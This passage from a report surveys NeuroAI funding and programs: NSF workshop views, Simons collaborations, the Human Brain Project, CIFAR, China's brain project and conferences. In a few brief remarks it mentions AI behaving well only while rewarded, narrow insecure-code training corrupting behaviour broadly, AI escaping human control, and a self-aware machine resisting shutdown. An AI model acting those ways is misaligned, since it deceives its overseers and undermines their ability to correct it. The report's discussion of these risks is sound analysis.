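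- Ali Minai of the University of Cincinnati wanted AI that is good by disposition, "dogs, not wolves". People learn values throughout childhood, while most language models get them as a late veneer. Minai cited an experiment in which training a model on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in many others.
- Christopher Kanan of the University of Rochester thought the main danger of today's systems was that too few people would control them. Kanan expected human-like AI with goals of its own by the mid-2030s, and thought alignment and control would become urgent then.
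- Shihab Shamma of the University of Maryland found the prospect of AI that reasons and shows feelings as people do "disturbing in its ethical, educational, and existential implications", and saw little effort to deal with it.

Minai's argument is the most useful of these for a funder because a team could test it experimentally. They could train one model with values included from the start and another with values added at the end, then compare how easily narrow training corrupts each. The analogy with dogs is weaker. Breeders could judge a dog by its behavior because it didn't know what they were selecting for, but a capable AI system may work out what its trainers reward and behave well only while they reward it.

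In a separate analysis, the students and postdocs listed three weaknesses of the field: education in ethics and safety, foresight about the risks of new technology, and the way grant reviewers and hiring committees evaluate contributions to ethics and safety. The last weakness discourages safety work, because a student who spends a year testing whether a new learning rule is safe has a year's less work to show a committee that only looks for new learning rules. NSF could help with little extra effort, since its reviewers already judge every proposal on its broader impacts as well as its intellectual merit. A call for NeuroAI proposals could ask them to consider safety as part of broader impacts.

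### What the revised paper left out

The revised paper gives less space to safety than the January report did. Its April and October 2026 versions have the same paragraph on ethics and safety, about 120 words long. Zador and colleagues warn that systems built to model emotions could manipulate people, and they want researchers to agree on safeguards while the field is still small. In the long run, they hope for robots with an "intrinsic ability to recognize and learn" what is ethical and safe, much as toddlers find out that hurting others has consequences. The revised paper also keeps in full the idea of mathematical guarantees for the lower levels of a robot's control, but it omits the January report's question about alignment, the threat of misuse and the students' complaint.

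Part of the reason is that the revised paper is far shorter, and dropping the personal statements removed most of what participants had written about alignment. The students' list allows a fairer comparison because some of it was kept. The revised paper includes their requests to revive MOSIS, a service that gave universities cheap access to chip manufacturing, and to give industry's old AI chips to academics. Of their points about ethics and safety, only a general call for ethics in training programs remains, with nothing about grants or hiring.

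Zador and Minai co-wrote the revised paper, and Kanan joined them for the October version. They probably haven't changed their minds, since a paper with 32 authors tends to keep what every group can agree on. But an NSF official who read only this version would see energy use presented as one of AI's three main problems, with twenty years of goals, and would not learn that anyone at the workshop had raised alignment.

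### What NSF can afford

For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress provided about $8.75 billion, close to the agency's 2022 budget of $8.8 billion but worth less after inflation. This was enough to keep existing programs going, but it leaves little for a new one on the scale the workshop's participants had in mind.

ARNI's funding looks fairly safe. By August 2025 the government had committed $11.9 million of the award, according to HigherGov, which tracks federal grants. The remaining $8 million or so depends on later budgets, but ARNI is funded through NSF's biology directorate as part of the agency's national program of AI institutes, and the White House had said it would maintain AI research even as it cut most other fields.

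The workshop's position is less secure, because the NSF staff whom Fellous and colleagues name in their report all work for the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. Its head, Kaye Husbands Fealing, gave the opening remarks on the second day. The directorate is NSF's smallest for research, with around $300 million a year before the cuts, and the White House singled out its fields for reduction. Congress mostly sets a total for NSF's research and leaves the agency to divide it, so a nearly level budget for NSF does not guarantee one for the social sciences.

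NSF's engineering or computing directorates could still fund the roadmap. They have more money and work on subjects the White House favors. This would suit the goals on chips and robots. It would be worse for the questions from the workshop's psychologists and language researchers, such as how children acquire values and what people lose by relying on AI. Minai's experiment would also have to compete with proposals for faster hardware.

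## The Simons Foundation and other supporters of basic neuroscience

Private foundations can back one research question for much longer than NSF can because they don't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. The Simons Foundation in New York has organized much of its brain research around this advantage. The mathematician and investor Jim Simons founded it with Marilyn Simons to support mathematics and basic science.

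Since 2012, the foundation has funded Simons Collaborations, in which many laboratories work on one question for a fixed term. A call for proposals that the UH Foundation reposted mentions 23 collaborations, plus two on autism. It offers $5 million to $12 million a year for ten years, with a review at year five. The money pays for students, postdocs, travel and meetings, according to the OneNeuro Initiative's *Four Johns Hopkins scholars selected for Simons Foundation collaborations* (2025).

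The Simons Foundation lets researchers suggest the questions. In its 2022 call, it committed $250 million over ten years to new neuroscience collaborations on the "basic principles of brain function" (Simons Foundation, 2022). It especially wanted ideas that other funders had overlooked or considered too risky, and it expected the winners to share their data and code. Researchers have much less freedom after the award than before it, because twenty laboratories that have agreed on a question can't easily drop it if it proves to be a poor one.

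Three of the collaborations matter most for NeuroAI.

| Collaboration | Term | Money | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Brain | Began July 2014 | Over $67 million for five years in its 2017 round | How does the activity of many neurons produce thought? |
| Ecological Neuroscience | Ten years from July 2025 | Over $8 million a year | How does the brain represent opportunities for action? |
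| Physics of Learning and Neural Computation | Four years from September 2025, with three more possible | Up to $2 million a year | Why do large neural networks work? |

### What a chair is for

The Simons Collaboration on Ecological Neuroscience (SCENE) has 20 principal investigators in six teams. Birmingham and Ligorio, in *Setting the SCENE for Neuroscience Breakthroughs*, put its total budget at $80 million. SCENE gets about twice as much money per year as ARNI and is funded for twice as long.

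SCENE's central idea is the affordance, or opportunity for action, a concept from James Gibson's school of ecological psychology. A chair affords sitting, and a perch affords landing for a bat. According to the Simons Foundation's *Ecological Neuroscience*, SCENE's researchers propose that one of the brain's core functions is to represent what an animal can do with an object. This differs from representing everything about the object, or only whether it signals a reward. If they are right, two gaps in a hedge that look different but are both wide enough for a bat should produce similar activity in some part of the bat's brain.

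To test this, researchers need to study animals in action. Cynthia Moss of Johns Hopkins leads a team that studies echolocating bats as they land and catch prey, according to Kavli NDI's *Simons Collaboration on Ecological Neuroscience (SCENE)*. Aaron Batista's team at the University of Pittsburgh will record brain activity during tasks that require precision and skill. Other teams work with rodents, primates and people. The collaboration's members include Andreas Tolias, who builds digital twins of the mouse visual cortex, and Kimberly Stachenfeld, who works partly at Google DeepMind.

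Theorists will combine recordings from several brain regions and use machine learning to look for affordances in them. Xaq Pitkow of Carnegie Mellon uses a framework called the partially observable Markov decision process, which AI researchers also use to design agents. It describes an animal that can't see the true state of the world and has to keep a belief about it. After each action, the animal updates the belief by the rule

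b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here b(s) is the probability the animal gave to state s before it acted, a is the action, and o is what it senses afterward. The sum is the prediction of where the action should have led, and the first factor corrects it using the new evidence. For a bat, s might be the position of a perch, a might be a turn of the wings, and o might be an echo. The animal then chooses the action that should bring the most reward in the long run.

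Scientists can observe a bat's actions and neurons but not its beliefs or what it values. Pitkow's team therefore wants to infer from an animal's choices what it values and how its brain encodes the information it needs, and then compare the results across tasks, brain areas and species.

Some ecological psychologists object to the name. *Some Thoughts on 'The Simons Collaboration on Ecological Neuroscience' (SCENE)* (2026), a blog post, points out that Gibson thought animals perceive affordances directly, without building an internal model. SCENE's members reject that view in Angelaki, Batista and colleagues (2026), *The Simons Collaboration on Ecological Neuroscience*. The post quotes them as calling a task ecological if the animal's actions change what it perceives, rewards arrive late enough that it must work out which action earned them, and part of the world is hidden.

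The dispute is mostly about a label, but partly about substance. The researchers chose tasks with hidden information and described them in terms of beliefs. This approach assumes that brains build internal models, and their experiments are unlikely to show otherwise. It also makes the results easier to use in AI, because their three conditions describe the problems that reinforcement learning researchers try to solve.

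### Curious agents

One early result concerns AI agents and includes no new brain data. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 "intrinsic motivations" to investigate how an agent should explore without an assigned task. These are formulas that reward an agent based on its own experience. One family rewards curiosity, for example by giving the agent a reward when its predictions fail. Another rewards visits to unfamiliar situations, and a third rewards the ability to bring about distinct outcomes at will.

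Each agent built a world model, a network that predicts the results of each action, so that the agent could practice in simulation. In one experiment, the agents explored Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft, for 5 million steps. The researchers then discarded what each agent had learned about how to act, but kept its world model and stored experience, and gave the agent 500,000 steps to learn the game's real goals, such as crafting a stone pickaxe.

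The best agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch and had the same 500,000 steps. An agent starting from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well. The winning motivation, called Never Give Up, multiplies two kinds of novelty:

reward = (novelty within the current episode) × (novelty over the agent's lifetime).

The reward is therefore largest for situations that are new on both scales. In an earlier study, Keller and several of the same colleagues found that a motivation with two timescales reproduced both how zebrafish explore and their whole-brain activity.

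Counting the 5 million steps of exploration, the curious agent saw more of the game than the agent that learned from scratch. Its advantage is real only where free exploration is easy and practice at the task is difficult, as might be the case for a robot that can play in simulation before it starts work. The score of 15.8 was also the best among many combinations of motivation and world model, and the best combination differed from one test to another. The finding that simple curiosity often did as well as more elaborate versions is more dependable.

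SCENE and ARNI each funded part of the work of two of the four authors. Keller and colleagues measured how fast the agents adapted. They did not test whether a person could redirect or stop an agent that sets its own goals, although co-author Aran Nayebi works on that problem elsewhere.

### Between the senses and the muscles

SCENE follows an older program, the Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain. A group of scientists proposed the collaboration to Jim Simons, who wanted to know what happened in his brain when he thought about a mathematical problem, according to the Simons Foundation's *Why We Need Computation to Understand the Brain* (2026). Neuroscientists had mostly studied how the senses respond and how muscles move, often one neuron at a time. The collaboration would study what happens in between, such as decisions, memories and motives, by recording from many neurons at once.

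The Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain launched with 37 projects, according to the Simons Foundation's *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain* (2014), and brought theorists together with experimentalists. The 2017 round funded 20 larger projects, averaging five investigators each. The foundation's programs usually run for ten years, so this one should have ended by now, but the Simons Foundation (2025) still listed it as current in April 2025.

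The program's plan included artificial networks from early on. The Simons Foundation's *Scientific Mission* for the program describes how theorists build networks whose units feed back on one another, as real neurons do, and get them to perform a task. The theorists then work out how the network performs the task and propose experiments to test whether the brain uses the same mechanism. This is a stricter standard than a high brain-similarity score, because experimenters who can switch neurons on and off can test the mechanism directly.

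The most useful product for AI researchers may be the data from the International Brain Laboratory, which started as one of the 2017 projects and now has 22 laboratories in six countries. Twelve member laboratories recorded half a million neurons in mice making decisions, according to the Simons Foundation's *International Brain Laboratory Accepting Applications for New Collaborative Projects* (2025). Large models need this much consistent data, and the ARNI model that learned from 83 mice was trained on the consortium's recordings. In late 2025 the consortium invited outside teams to propose new projects and offered them the help of its engineers.

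### Neural networks as physical systems

The Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation is the only one of the three that is mainly about AI. Surya Ganguli, a physicist at Stanford, directs its 17 investigators, who include Yann LeCun and the Kempner Institute's Cengiz Pehlevan. Its funding of up to $2 million a year comes to about $118,000 per investigator, including overhead, which is roughly the cost of one postdoc. This is enough for theory and small experiments, but not for training a large language model.

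They treat a neural network as physicists treat a material, in which billions of simple parts interact and produce behavior that no single part has. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, gives an example. Training a network is like rolling a ball downhill, where height is the network's error and each parameter is a direction the ball can move in. One might expect the ball to get stuck in a high valley, but this seldom happens. To be stuck, the ball needs the ground to rise in every direction. If each direction were a coin flip, the probability of this with N parameters would be

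P(stuck) = (1/2)ᴺ,

or about one in a thousand for ten parameters and practically zero for a billion. Real landscapes are not coin flips, and near the bottom most directions do go up, so valleys exist there. The argument still helps explain why training usually reaches a low error.

The Simons Foundation describes the aim of the collaboration as understanding how networks "learn, compute, scale, reason and imagine." The Pehlevan Group's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025) uses almost the same list, but gives the aim as to "understand and improve" how networks do these things. The second version is probably more realistic. Eva Silverstein, another member, hopes that theory will show how to build smaller networks that do more, according to Stanford University's *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*.

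### Kavli, Wu Tsai and Gatsby

Other donors support basic neuroscience mostly by paying for places, which then choose their own questions.

The Kavli Foundation endows institutes at universities. In 2015 it added three for neuroscience, each with a $20 million endowment funded equally by the foundation and the host university. One is the Kavli Neuroscience Discovery Institute at Johns Hopkins, which brings together neuroscience, engineering and data science and co-sponsored the 2024 NIH workshop. If the university spends 4.5% of the endowment each year, the institute gets about $900,000 a year, about a ninth of SCENE's budget.

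Joseph Tsai, a co-founder of Alibaba, and Clara Wu Tsai have given money to neuroscience institutes at Stanford and Yale that now bear their name. Neither sum appears to be public. The Yale institute was founded in 2021 to study human cognition. Of its three centers, the Center for Neurocomputation and Machine Intelligence is closest to NeuroAI. At the Stanford institute, where Ganguli is a member, a center for mind, brain, computation and technology trains graduate students to combine theory with experiments.

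The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, set up by the British businessman and politician David Sainsbury, has supported the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London since 1998. The unit's handful of faculty study the theory of both brains and machine learning. Its first director was Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met there as researchers before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. Of the funding described in this section, Gatsby's may have had the largest effect on AI, although the foundation was funding theoretical neuroscience.

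### Whether basic science needs a safety aim

All these donors fund research mainly to gain understanding, with better AI as a possible by-product. The announcement of the 2022 Simons call does not mention AI. The launch announcements for SCENE and Physics of Learning do not mention AI safety, and neither does the Global Brain's scientific mission. Kavli, the Tsais and Gatsby give largely through endowments and long-term support, so there are fewer public calls to check.

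Ganguli cares about the subject, though his views are his own and not the foundation's. In the essay he calls for AI "aligned with human needs", and he told Stanford University that developers use ad hoc methods to give language models human values and may not have found the best way.

There is a good case for leaving safety out of the call. A foundation does best in fields its staff and reviewers know, and experts on bat navigation are poorly placed to judge a proposal on deceptive language models. If the call required a safety aim, most applicants would add a paragraph and leave their research unchanged, much as some posters at the NIH workshop included a perfunctory sentence on ethics. Useful knowledge also tends to come from unexpected places. Nobody would have funded Hubel and Wiesel to improve image recognition, though their work later helped to do so, and a theory of how networks learn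 may eventually do more for safety than a hurried project on safety. Other funders can pay for safety research directly, but few will fund twenty laboratories for ten years to study how animals perceive which actions are available to them.

This argument is convincing for the Global Brain and for most of SCENE, whose results are a long way from any product. It is weaker for Physics of Learning, because a theory of how networks improve with scale also helps companies build more capable ones, and the members plan to publish everything. The Gatsby unit's history shows that a by-product of research can end up mattering more than its original purpose, and Hinton now warns that AI could escape human control.

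The foundation could allow for this without turning a physics program into a safety program. It must decide by about 2029 whether to extend Physics of Learning for three more years, and it could then ask the members whether their theories can predict when a trained network will fail or behave differently in new conditions. That scientific question suits physicists, and the answer would help people who work on safety.

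## National programs in Europe, Canada, Israel and China

In 2013, the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of its first two "Flagships", ten-year research programs that it hoped would also help European industry. The project was a much larger investment than any Simons Collaboration.

The Human Brain Project's planned budget was €1 billion. It ended up with €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert report for the European Commission, treats the whole €607 million as EU money. This seems to be a mistake, since EBRAINS's *Human Brain Project* includes partners' contributions in that total. Both the total and the EU share are much larger than ARNI's award, but 155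 institutions took part in the project. An even split of the €607 million over ten years would have given each about €390,000 a year, close to what ARNI's members would get from an even split of its award.

### The fight over simulation

The original proposal's ultimate aim was "to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the project, wanted to build the model from the bottom up by simulating neurons in biological detail and connecting them, using supercomputers to run the result. The argument is that nobody knows in advance which details matter, so it is safest to include as many as possible and see what the model does.

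Critics thought it was far too early, because a model can fit recordings without working as the brain does. They wanted experiments on perception, memory and behavior to constrain the models, but the project planned to drop much of that work from its core.

In July 2014 several hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the European Commission for an evaluation of the Human Brain Project's governance and science. In March 2015 a 27-member mediation committee recommended fewer and more achievable goals, more research on cognition and whole-brain systems, and open calls to bring in outside groups. The project accepted the recommendations and changed its leadership.

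Pipa and colleagues found that the project scaled back its cognitive research during the restructuring and abruptly changed the groups doing it, though a later open call attracted very good proposals. They also concluded that the project's whole-brain models still could not represent processes such as cognition, so the critics seem to have been right on that point.

The most promising medical result, the Virtual Epileptic Patient, used much coarser models than Markram had in mind. It is a digital twin for people whose seizures don't respond to drugs. Researchers use brain scans to map the connections between a patient's brain regions, and model each region with equations that can produce a seizure. They then adjust the equations' parameters until the model reproduces seizures recorded with electrodes inside the patient's head. The adjusted parameters suggest where the seizures start, which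 a surgeon needs to know. A trial planned for 356 patients in 13 French hospitals was testing the method, but had no results when the assessment was completed in July 2024.

### Machines that run faster than brains

The project's most plausible contribution to AI is its neuromorphic computing. A conventional supercomputer needs several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large brain network. At three minutes per second, simulating a day of learning would take six months.

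The project supported two machines that avoid this problem. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, uses many simple digital processors and runs at the same speed as a real brain, which suits robots. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, uses analog circuits whose voltages behave like those of neurons. It runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, so it could simulate that day of learning in about nine seconds. Both machines existed before the project, which paid for software that let outsiders use them and for a second generation of each. A spin-off company in Dresden now sells SpiNNaker2 and has worked with BMW and Infineon on pilot projects.

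Such machines need learning rules that suit them. The usual way to train a network with memory is to store everything it did and work backward through the record, which takes a lot of memory and is not something a brain could plausibly do. A team in Graz developed an alternative called e-prop, in which each connection changes by

Δwⱼᵢ = −η Σₜ Lⱼ(t) · eⱼᵢ(t).

Here wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and η is a small step size. The trace eⱼᵢ(t) is a running record kept at the connection of how recent activity there has affected neuron j. Lⱼ(t) is a signal sent to neuron j that measures the error in the network's output. Both are available as the network runs, so nothing has to be replayed. The rule is approximate because it ignores some of the ways a neuron's firing affects later errors through other neurons.

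The original proposal did not use the term AI, and the project turned toward AI in the modern sense only as deep learning took off elsewhere. Pipa and colleagues call the resulting work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented" and write that few of its products had reached the project's shared platform. Their report is otherwise full of praise, so this criticism is probably fair. The NeuroAI white paper made much the same complaint about NSF's institutes, and the project's far larger budget had not solved the problem.

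### After 2023

The Human Brain Project's shared platform, EBRAINS, is still running after the project's end. It gives researchers access to brain atlases, data, simulation software and the neuromorphic machines. According to EBRAINS, its current Commission grant is €38 million for January 2024 to December 2026. That is less than €13 million a year, compared with the roughly €40 million a year the EU gave the Human Brain Project. The grants website fundsforNGOs lists a further Commission call worth €32 million, which closed in June 2026 and would presumably keep the platform going. The call covers neuroscience, brain medicine and brain-inspired technology, and mentions digital brain twins and AI-powered data platforms. Europe now funds tools that researchers can use to pursue their own theories, instead of backing one theory of how to study the brain, and this change was probably wise after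 2014.

### Ethicists on the payroll

The Human Brain Project took ethics more seriously than most brain programs. *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023) collects essays by its ethics team. In the preface, two of the team's first leaders say that other large brain initiatives, unlike the project, treat ethics as regulation rather than research. This is a little unfair to the NIH BRAIN Initiative, which has also funded neuroethics research. But the European team had its own subproject from the beginning, and a share of the budget.

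Much of the team's work was in neuroethics, on subjects such as consciousness and the privacy of brain data. EU rules on military use allowed only civilian research, and the team went further than they required. Its ethicists pointed out that civilian results can still be used for surveillance or policing, and the project set up a working group where scientists could raise such concerns.

*Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project* (Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues, 2018) discusses how a brain project should manage the "existential risk potential" of general AI. The Human Brain Project, a public program, funded this work. The paper is about how an organization notices and handles such questions, not how to make an AI system controllable.

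The team followed this with the Human Brain Project's *Opinion on Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which made six recommendations. Three concerned research on what happens when companies commercialize the project's AI or when it goes abroad. FLAG-ERA's *RRI in SGA3* (2021), a slide deck on the project's last phase, lists a task on the ethics and philosophy of AI within one of the scientific work packages, so that ethicists would work alongside modelers. There is no comparable task for technical AI safety.

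### Canada's small program with famous members

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, has had more influence on AI than the Human Brain Project, probably for much less money. In 2004, when most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, it started a program called Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception under Geoffrey Hinton. The program later became Learning in Machines & Brains, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun as co-directors. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning.

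CIFAR brings its members together regularly while they keep their jobs at universities and companies. It doesn't deserve all the credit for deep learning, since Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were working on neural networks long before 2004. But the researchers had good reason to value meeting each other, because their grant reviewers thought they were wrong.

CIFAR renewed the program in 2025. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind now direct it. According to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, the program uses neuroscience to understand learning in machines and machine learning to understand brains, and it favors basic questions over short-term technology. Its subjects include memory and credit assignment, the problem of finding which of a network's connections contributed to an error. Blake Richards of McGill and Joel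 Zylberberg led a workshop on what it would take to build large AI models of brain activity, including who would pay for them.

Richards also belongs to Mila, which Bengio founded. UNIQUE, a separate network supported by Quebec's public research fund, links Montreal's AI researchers with its neuroscientists. The federal government funds Mila through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which began in 2017 with C$125 million and received another C$443 million in the 2021 budget. CIFAR runs much of the strategy and uses it to pay for research chairs. Six of the 23 fellows in the Learning in Machines & Brains program hold one of these chairs.

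The program's description does not mention AI safety, alignment or neuroethics. The closest topic is Bengio's research on systems that cope with situations unlike their training, which CIFAR presents as a way to catch up with human abilities. Bengio has since made safety a priority and founded LawZero, a safety nonprofit, and he still chairs the program's advisory committee. LeCun, another adviser, thinks fears of AI escaping human control are badly overblown. With both of them as advisers, the program would have trouble agreeing on a safety aim.

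CIFAR funds AI safety outside its Learning in Machines & Brains program. In November 2024 Canada's federal government launched an AI safety institute with C$50 million over five years, and CIFAR runs one of the institute's research programs. CIFAR also backs the UK's Alignment Project. Learning in Machines & Brains is older than the institute and has a different mix of supporters, including Brain Canada and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which gave $475,000 for research on causality.

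CIFAR's NeuroAI and AI safety work therefore have support from the same government and potentially share some researchers. They don't appear to share a program budget, so a cut to one would not automatically help or hurt the other, and the safety grants can't be counted as evidence of what the NeuroAI program favors. CIFAR could easily connect the two, since researchers who study how brains assign credit would have much to discuss with those who study what AI systems are learning.

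### An Israeli partner for the Kempner

The Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem is known for computational neuroscience, which uses mathematics to explain how networks of neurons work. It is a weaker example of a national program because it belongs to a state-supported university but is named after private donors.

In May 2026 the center and Harvard's Kempner Institute announced a NeuroAI collaboration. It will include exchanges of faculty and trainees, workshops and perhaps later joint projects (Kempner Institute, 2026). Neither institution announced a funding amount, and the agreement mostly formalizes existing ties. Haim Sompolinsky, whose theory of attention layers was mentioned earlier with the Kempner's interpretability research, holds positions at both institutions. Daphna Weinshall, a computer scientist from Jerusalem, is a visiting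 scholar at the Kempner.

The partners want to use AI to study how brains learn and to take ideas from biology for "more efficient, robust, and reliable AI systems". The announcement doesn't mention alignment or neuroethics, and that phrase is its closest reference to safety.

### Brain-inspired computing in China's plans

China made brain-inspired technology a national goal before it did the same for AI. A 2016 government plan listed "brain science and brain-inspired research" as a major project but not AI, which it mentioned only elsewhere, according to NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers brain-inspired AI, maps of the brain's wiring and brain-computer interfaces.

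The China Brain Project started in September 2021, after six years of preparation. Its first phase has 59 projects and a budget of about 3.2 billion yuan, according to Lu's *China Brain Project*. That was roughly $500 million at the time, or a little over $8 million per project. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's budget for 2022 alone was larger than that total.

Chinese officials call the plan "one body, two wings". The body is research on how the brain produces cognition, and the wings are treatments for brain disorders and brain-inspired technology. The first phase has five directions:

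- the principles of cognition;
- disorders that impair it;
- brain development in children and adolescents;
- brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces;
- shared technology platforms.

Only one of these is mainly about computing, so neuroscience and medicine probably get most of the money. None is about neuroethics or AI safety. Patients' health is a central aim of the project, but this is a reason to study disease and is little evidence of how China's planners view the risks of brain-like machines.

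### Yi Zeng's two careers

In China, Yi Zeng works on both brain-inspired AI and AI safety. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and directs its Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab. Since 2013 Zeng has led BrainCog, a software platform for simulating animal brains and building AI from the same parts. Zeng is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the founding director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists Zeng as a member of two national bodies for AI ethics and governance.

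BrainCog's stated long-term goal is to build conscious artificial beings "with or beyond human-level intelligence" that live with people in a "symbiotic society". Zeng presents this as part of the solution to AI safety, although many safety researchers would want to avoid it.

*Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that today's AI doesn't really understand anything because it processes information without any sense of self. The paper proposes building a self in five levels. A system would first learn to perceive, then to recognize its own body, act on its own motives, tell its own mind from other minds, and finally form a concept of itself. Zeng's safety work relates to the fourth level. A machine that can model what others feel could develop empathy, and might then treat people well because it cared about them and not because a rule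 required it. Zeng calls the wider program, in which people and AI adapt to each other, "super co-alignment".

Zeng's approach has some merit because rules written in advance will miss cases, and a system that understood and shared people's concerns could handle the ones nobody had anticipated. But a system could also understand what people feel without caring about it, as con artists do. A machine with a self and its own motives might also have more reason to resist being switched off, and current language models already cause problems even though nobody designed them to have a self. The approach would be more convincing with evidence that the system's empathy persists when it conflicts with its other goals.

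Zeng leads both lines of work. They also partly share an institution, since BrainCog places both the brain-inspired lab and Zeng's older center for AI ethics in the Institute of Automation. It is unclear whether they share funding, because the public profiles don't list funders for either. The safety laboratory probably has at least some support that the brain-inspired lab does not, because the city awards its "Beijing Key Laboratory" designation, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national body. There is no sign that the China Brain Project pays for the safety work.

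## Conferences and summer schools

In the mid-1990s, theoretical and experimental neuroscientists rarely went to the same conferences. The machine learning conference NeurIPS had once included researchers who studied both biological and artificial neural networks, but by then neuroscience had become a minor part of it. In 1996, Anthony Zador, then a postdoc, began organizing small, invitation-only workshops, the first in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He recalls in The Transmitter's *The origins of COSYNE* that he gave experimenters more of the talks because he suspected that theorists would be more patient with the other group's jargon.

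Zador believes conferences are essential for creating scientific communities, and his choice of speakers shows how much organizers can influence a young field. NeuroAI has few departments of its own, so the people who pick the talks help decide what counts as a contribution. Conferences also help students find supervisors and funders find applicants.

### Cosyne and CCN

The workshops grew into Cosyne (Computational and Systems Neuroscience), which Zador founded in 2004 with Alex Pouget, Carlos Brody and Mike Shadlen, according to Cosyne. The first meeting had 200 participants. The March 2026 meeting in Lisbon had 1,366, according to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a blog post by a neuroscientist who attended. Tatiana Engel, one of that meeting's two general chairs, had helped lead Cold Spring Harbor's NeuroAI program before moving to Princeton.

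Most of the work at Cosyne is about how neural circuits underlie sensing, learning and decision-making. The organizers limit the conference's size and hold only one talk at a time in the main meeting, so that everyone hears the same talks. Talks on AI therefore compete with talks on brains for the same slots. An executive committee picks the invited speakers, and a program committee chooses the other talks from submitted abstracts.

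Companies and nonprofits sponsor Cosyne, and most of their money pays for student travel. In 2026 each travel grant was worth at least €500, according to Cosyne's announcement. For the March 2027 meeting in Montréal, most grants will cover registration and sometimes a hotel room instead of providing cash, so they will probably help less with the cost of a flight from another continent. Funders also come to recruit. At the Lisbon meeting, the Simons Foundation held a party where its scientific staff answered questions about funding, according to its *COSYNE Social*.

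Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN) began in 2017 and held its ninth meeting at New York University in August 2026. It puts more emphasis on human cognition and on comparing brains with AI models. CCN's *9th Annual Conference Cognitive Computational Neuroscience* lists subjects including interpretability and representational alignment. No attendance figure seems to be public, but the poster numbers in CCN's *All Posters* for 2025 went up to 199, apparently for each session.

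At CCN, researchers who disagree about method can organize a debate together, in a format called a Generative Adversarial Collaboration. One of the three in 2026 asked whether NeuroAI is using the right methods to understand the mind and brain. CCN's *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* lists among that debate's organizers Martin Schrimpf, who runs Brain-Score, and Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who has long argued that such scores are poor evidence of whether a network works as the brain does. If the field came to agree with Bowers, a high brain score would no longer be enough for a paper, and researchers would have to run controlled experiments on their models, as psychologists do on people.

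### Meetings with NeuroAI as their subject

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory started the conference From Neuroscience to Artificially Intelligent Systems (NAISys) in 2020 to look for findings about brains that could improve AI, and planned to hold it every two years. The Chen Institute, a private funder of brain research, sponsored the second meeting, in April 2022. Zador organized the 2024 meeting with Blake Richards and Doris Tsao, weeks before all three worked on the NIH workshop. *Great minds think AI* (Sandoval, 2024) reported that its subjects ranged from brain-like hardware to a drone with controls modeled on fruit fly vision. Another meeting was due in 2026, but there is no public sign of one.

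In December 2024, NeuroAI had its own workshop at NeurIPS, a conference that Zador thought had abandoned neuroscience. *Call for Papers* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi et al., 2024) lists Zador and Yoshua Bengio among the seven organizers. The workshop had six keynotes, three short talks, two poster sessions and a panel. Joseph Monaco, who had just co-organized the NIH workshop, spoke about the agency's NeuroAI plans in *NeuroAI at NIH/BRAIN Initiative* (Monaco, 2024).

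The NeurIPS workshop did not formally publish its papers, so authors could present work they had also submitted elsewhere. This helps researchers who need publications in two fields, but presenting there adds little to the publication record that a hiring committee considers. A similar workshop with different organizers did publish its papers. It took place in Singapore in January 2026 at AAAI, another large AI conference. AAAI's *Neuro for AI & AI for Neuro* describes sessions on using the cortex's circuitry to design AI and on using AI to analyze recordings of neurons.

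The Kempner Institute's Frontiers in NeuroAI, held in June 2025, was the largest of these meetings by the institute's own count of more than 1,000 participants from 37 countries. That count includes people who watched online, so it isn't comparable with Cosyne's figure.

Government funding programs have shaped some smaller meetings. Researchers in an NSF-supported network on bio-inspired computing started an annual NeuroAI meeting in Seattle. The sixth, held at the Allen Institute in August 2026, was about how different brain areas interact, according to the University of Washington's *NeuroAI 2026* (2026). In July 2025, a full-day workshop at the computational neuroscience meeting CNS in Florence took its goals from the BRAIN Initiative, though the initiative did not sponsor the workshop or have any connection with it.

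### Telluride and Neuromatch

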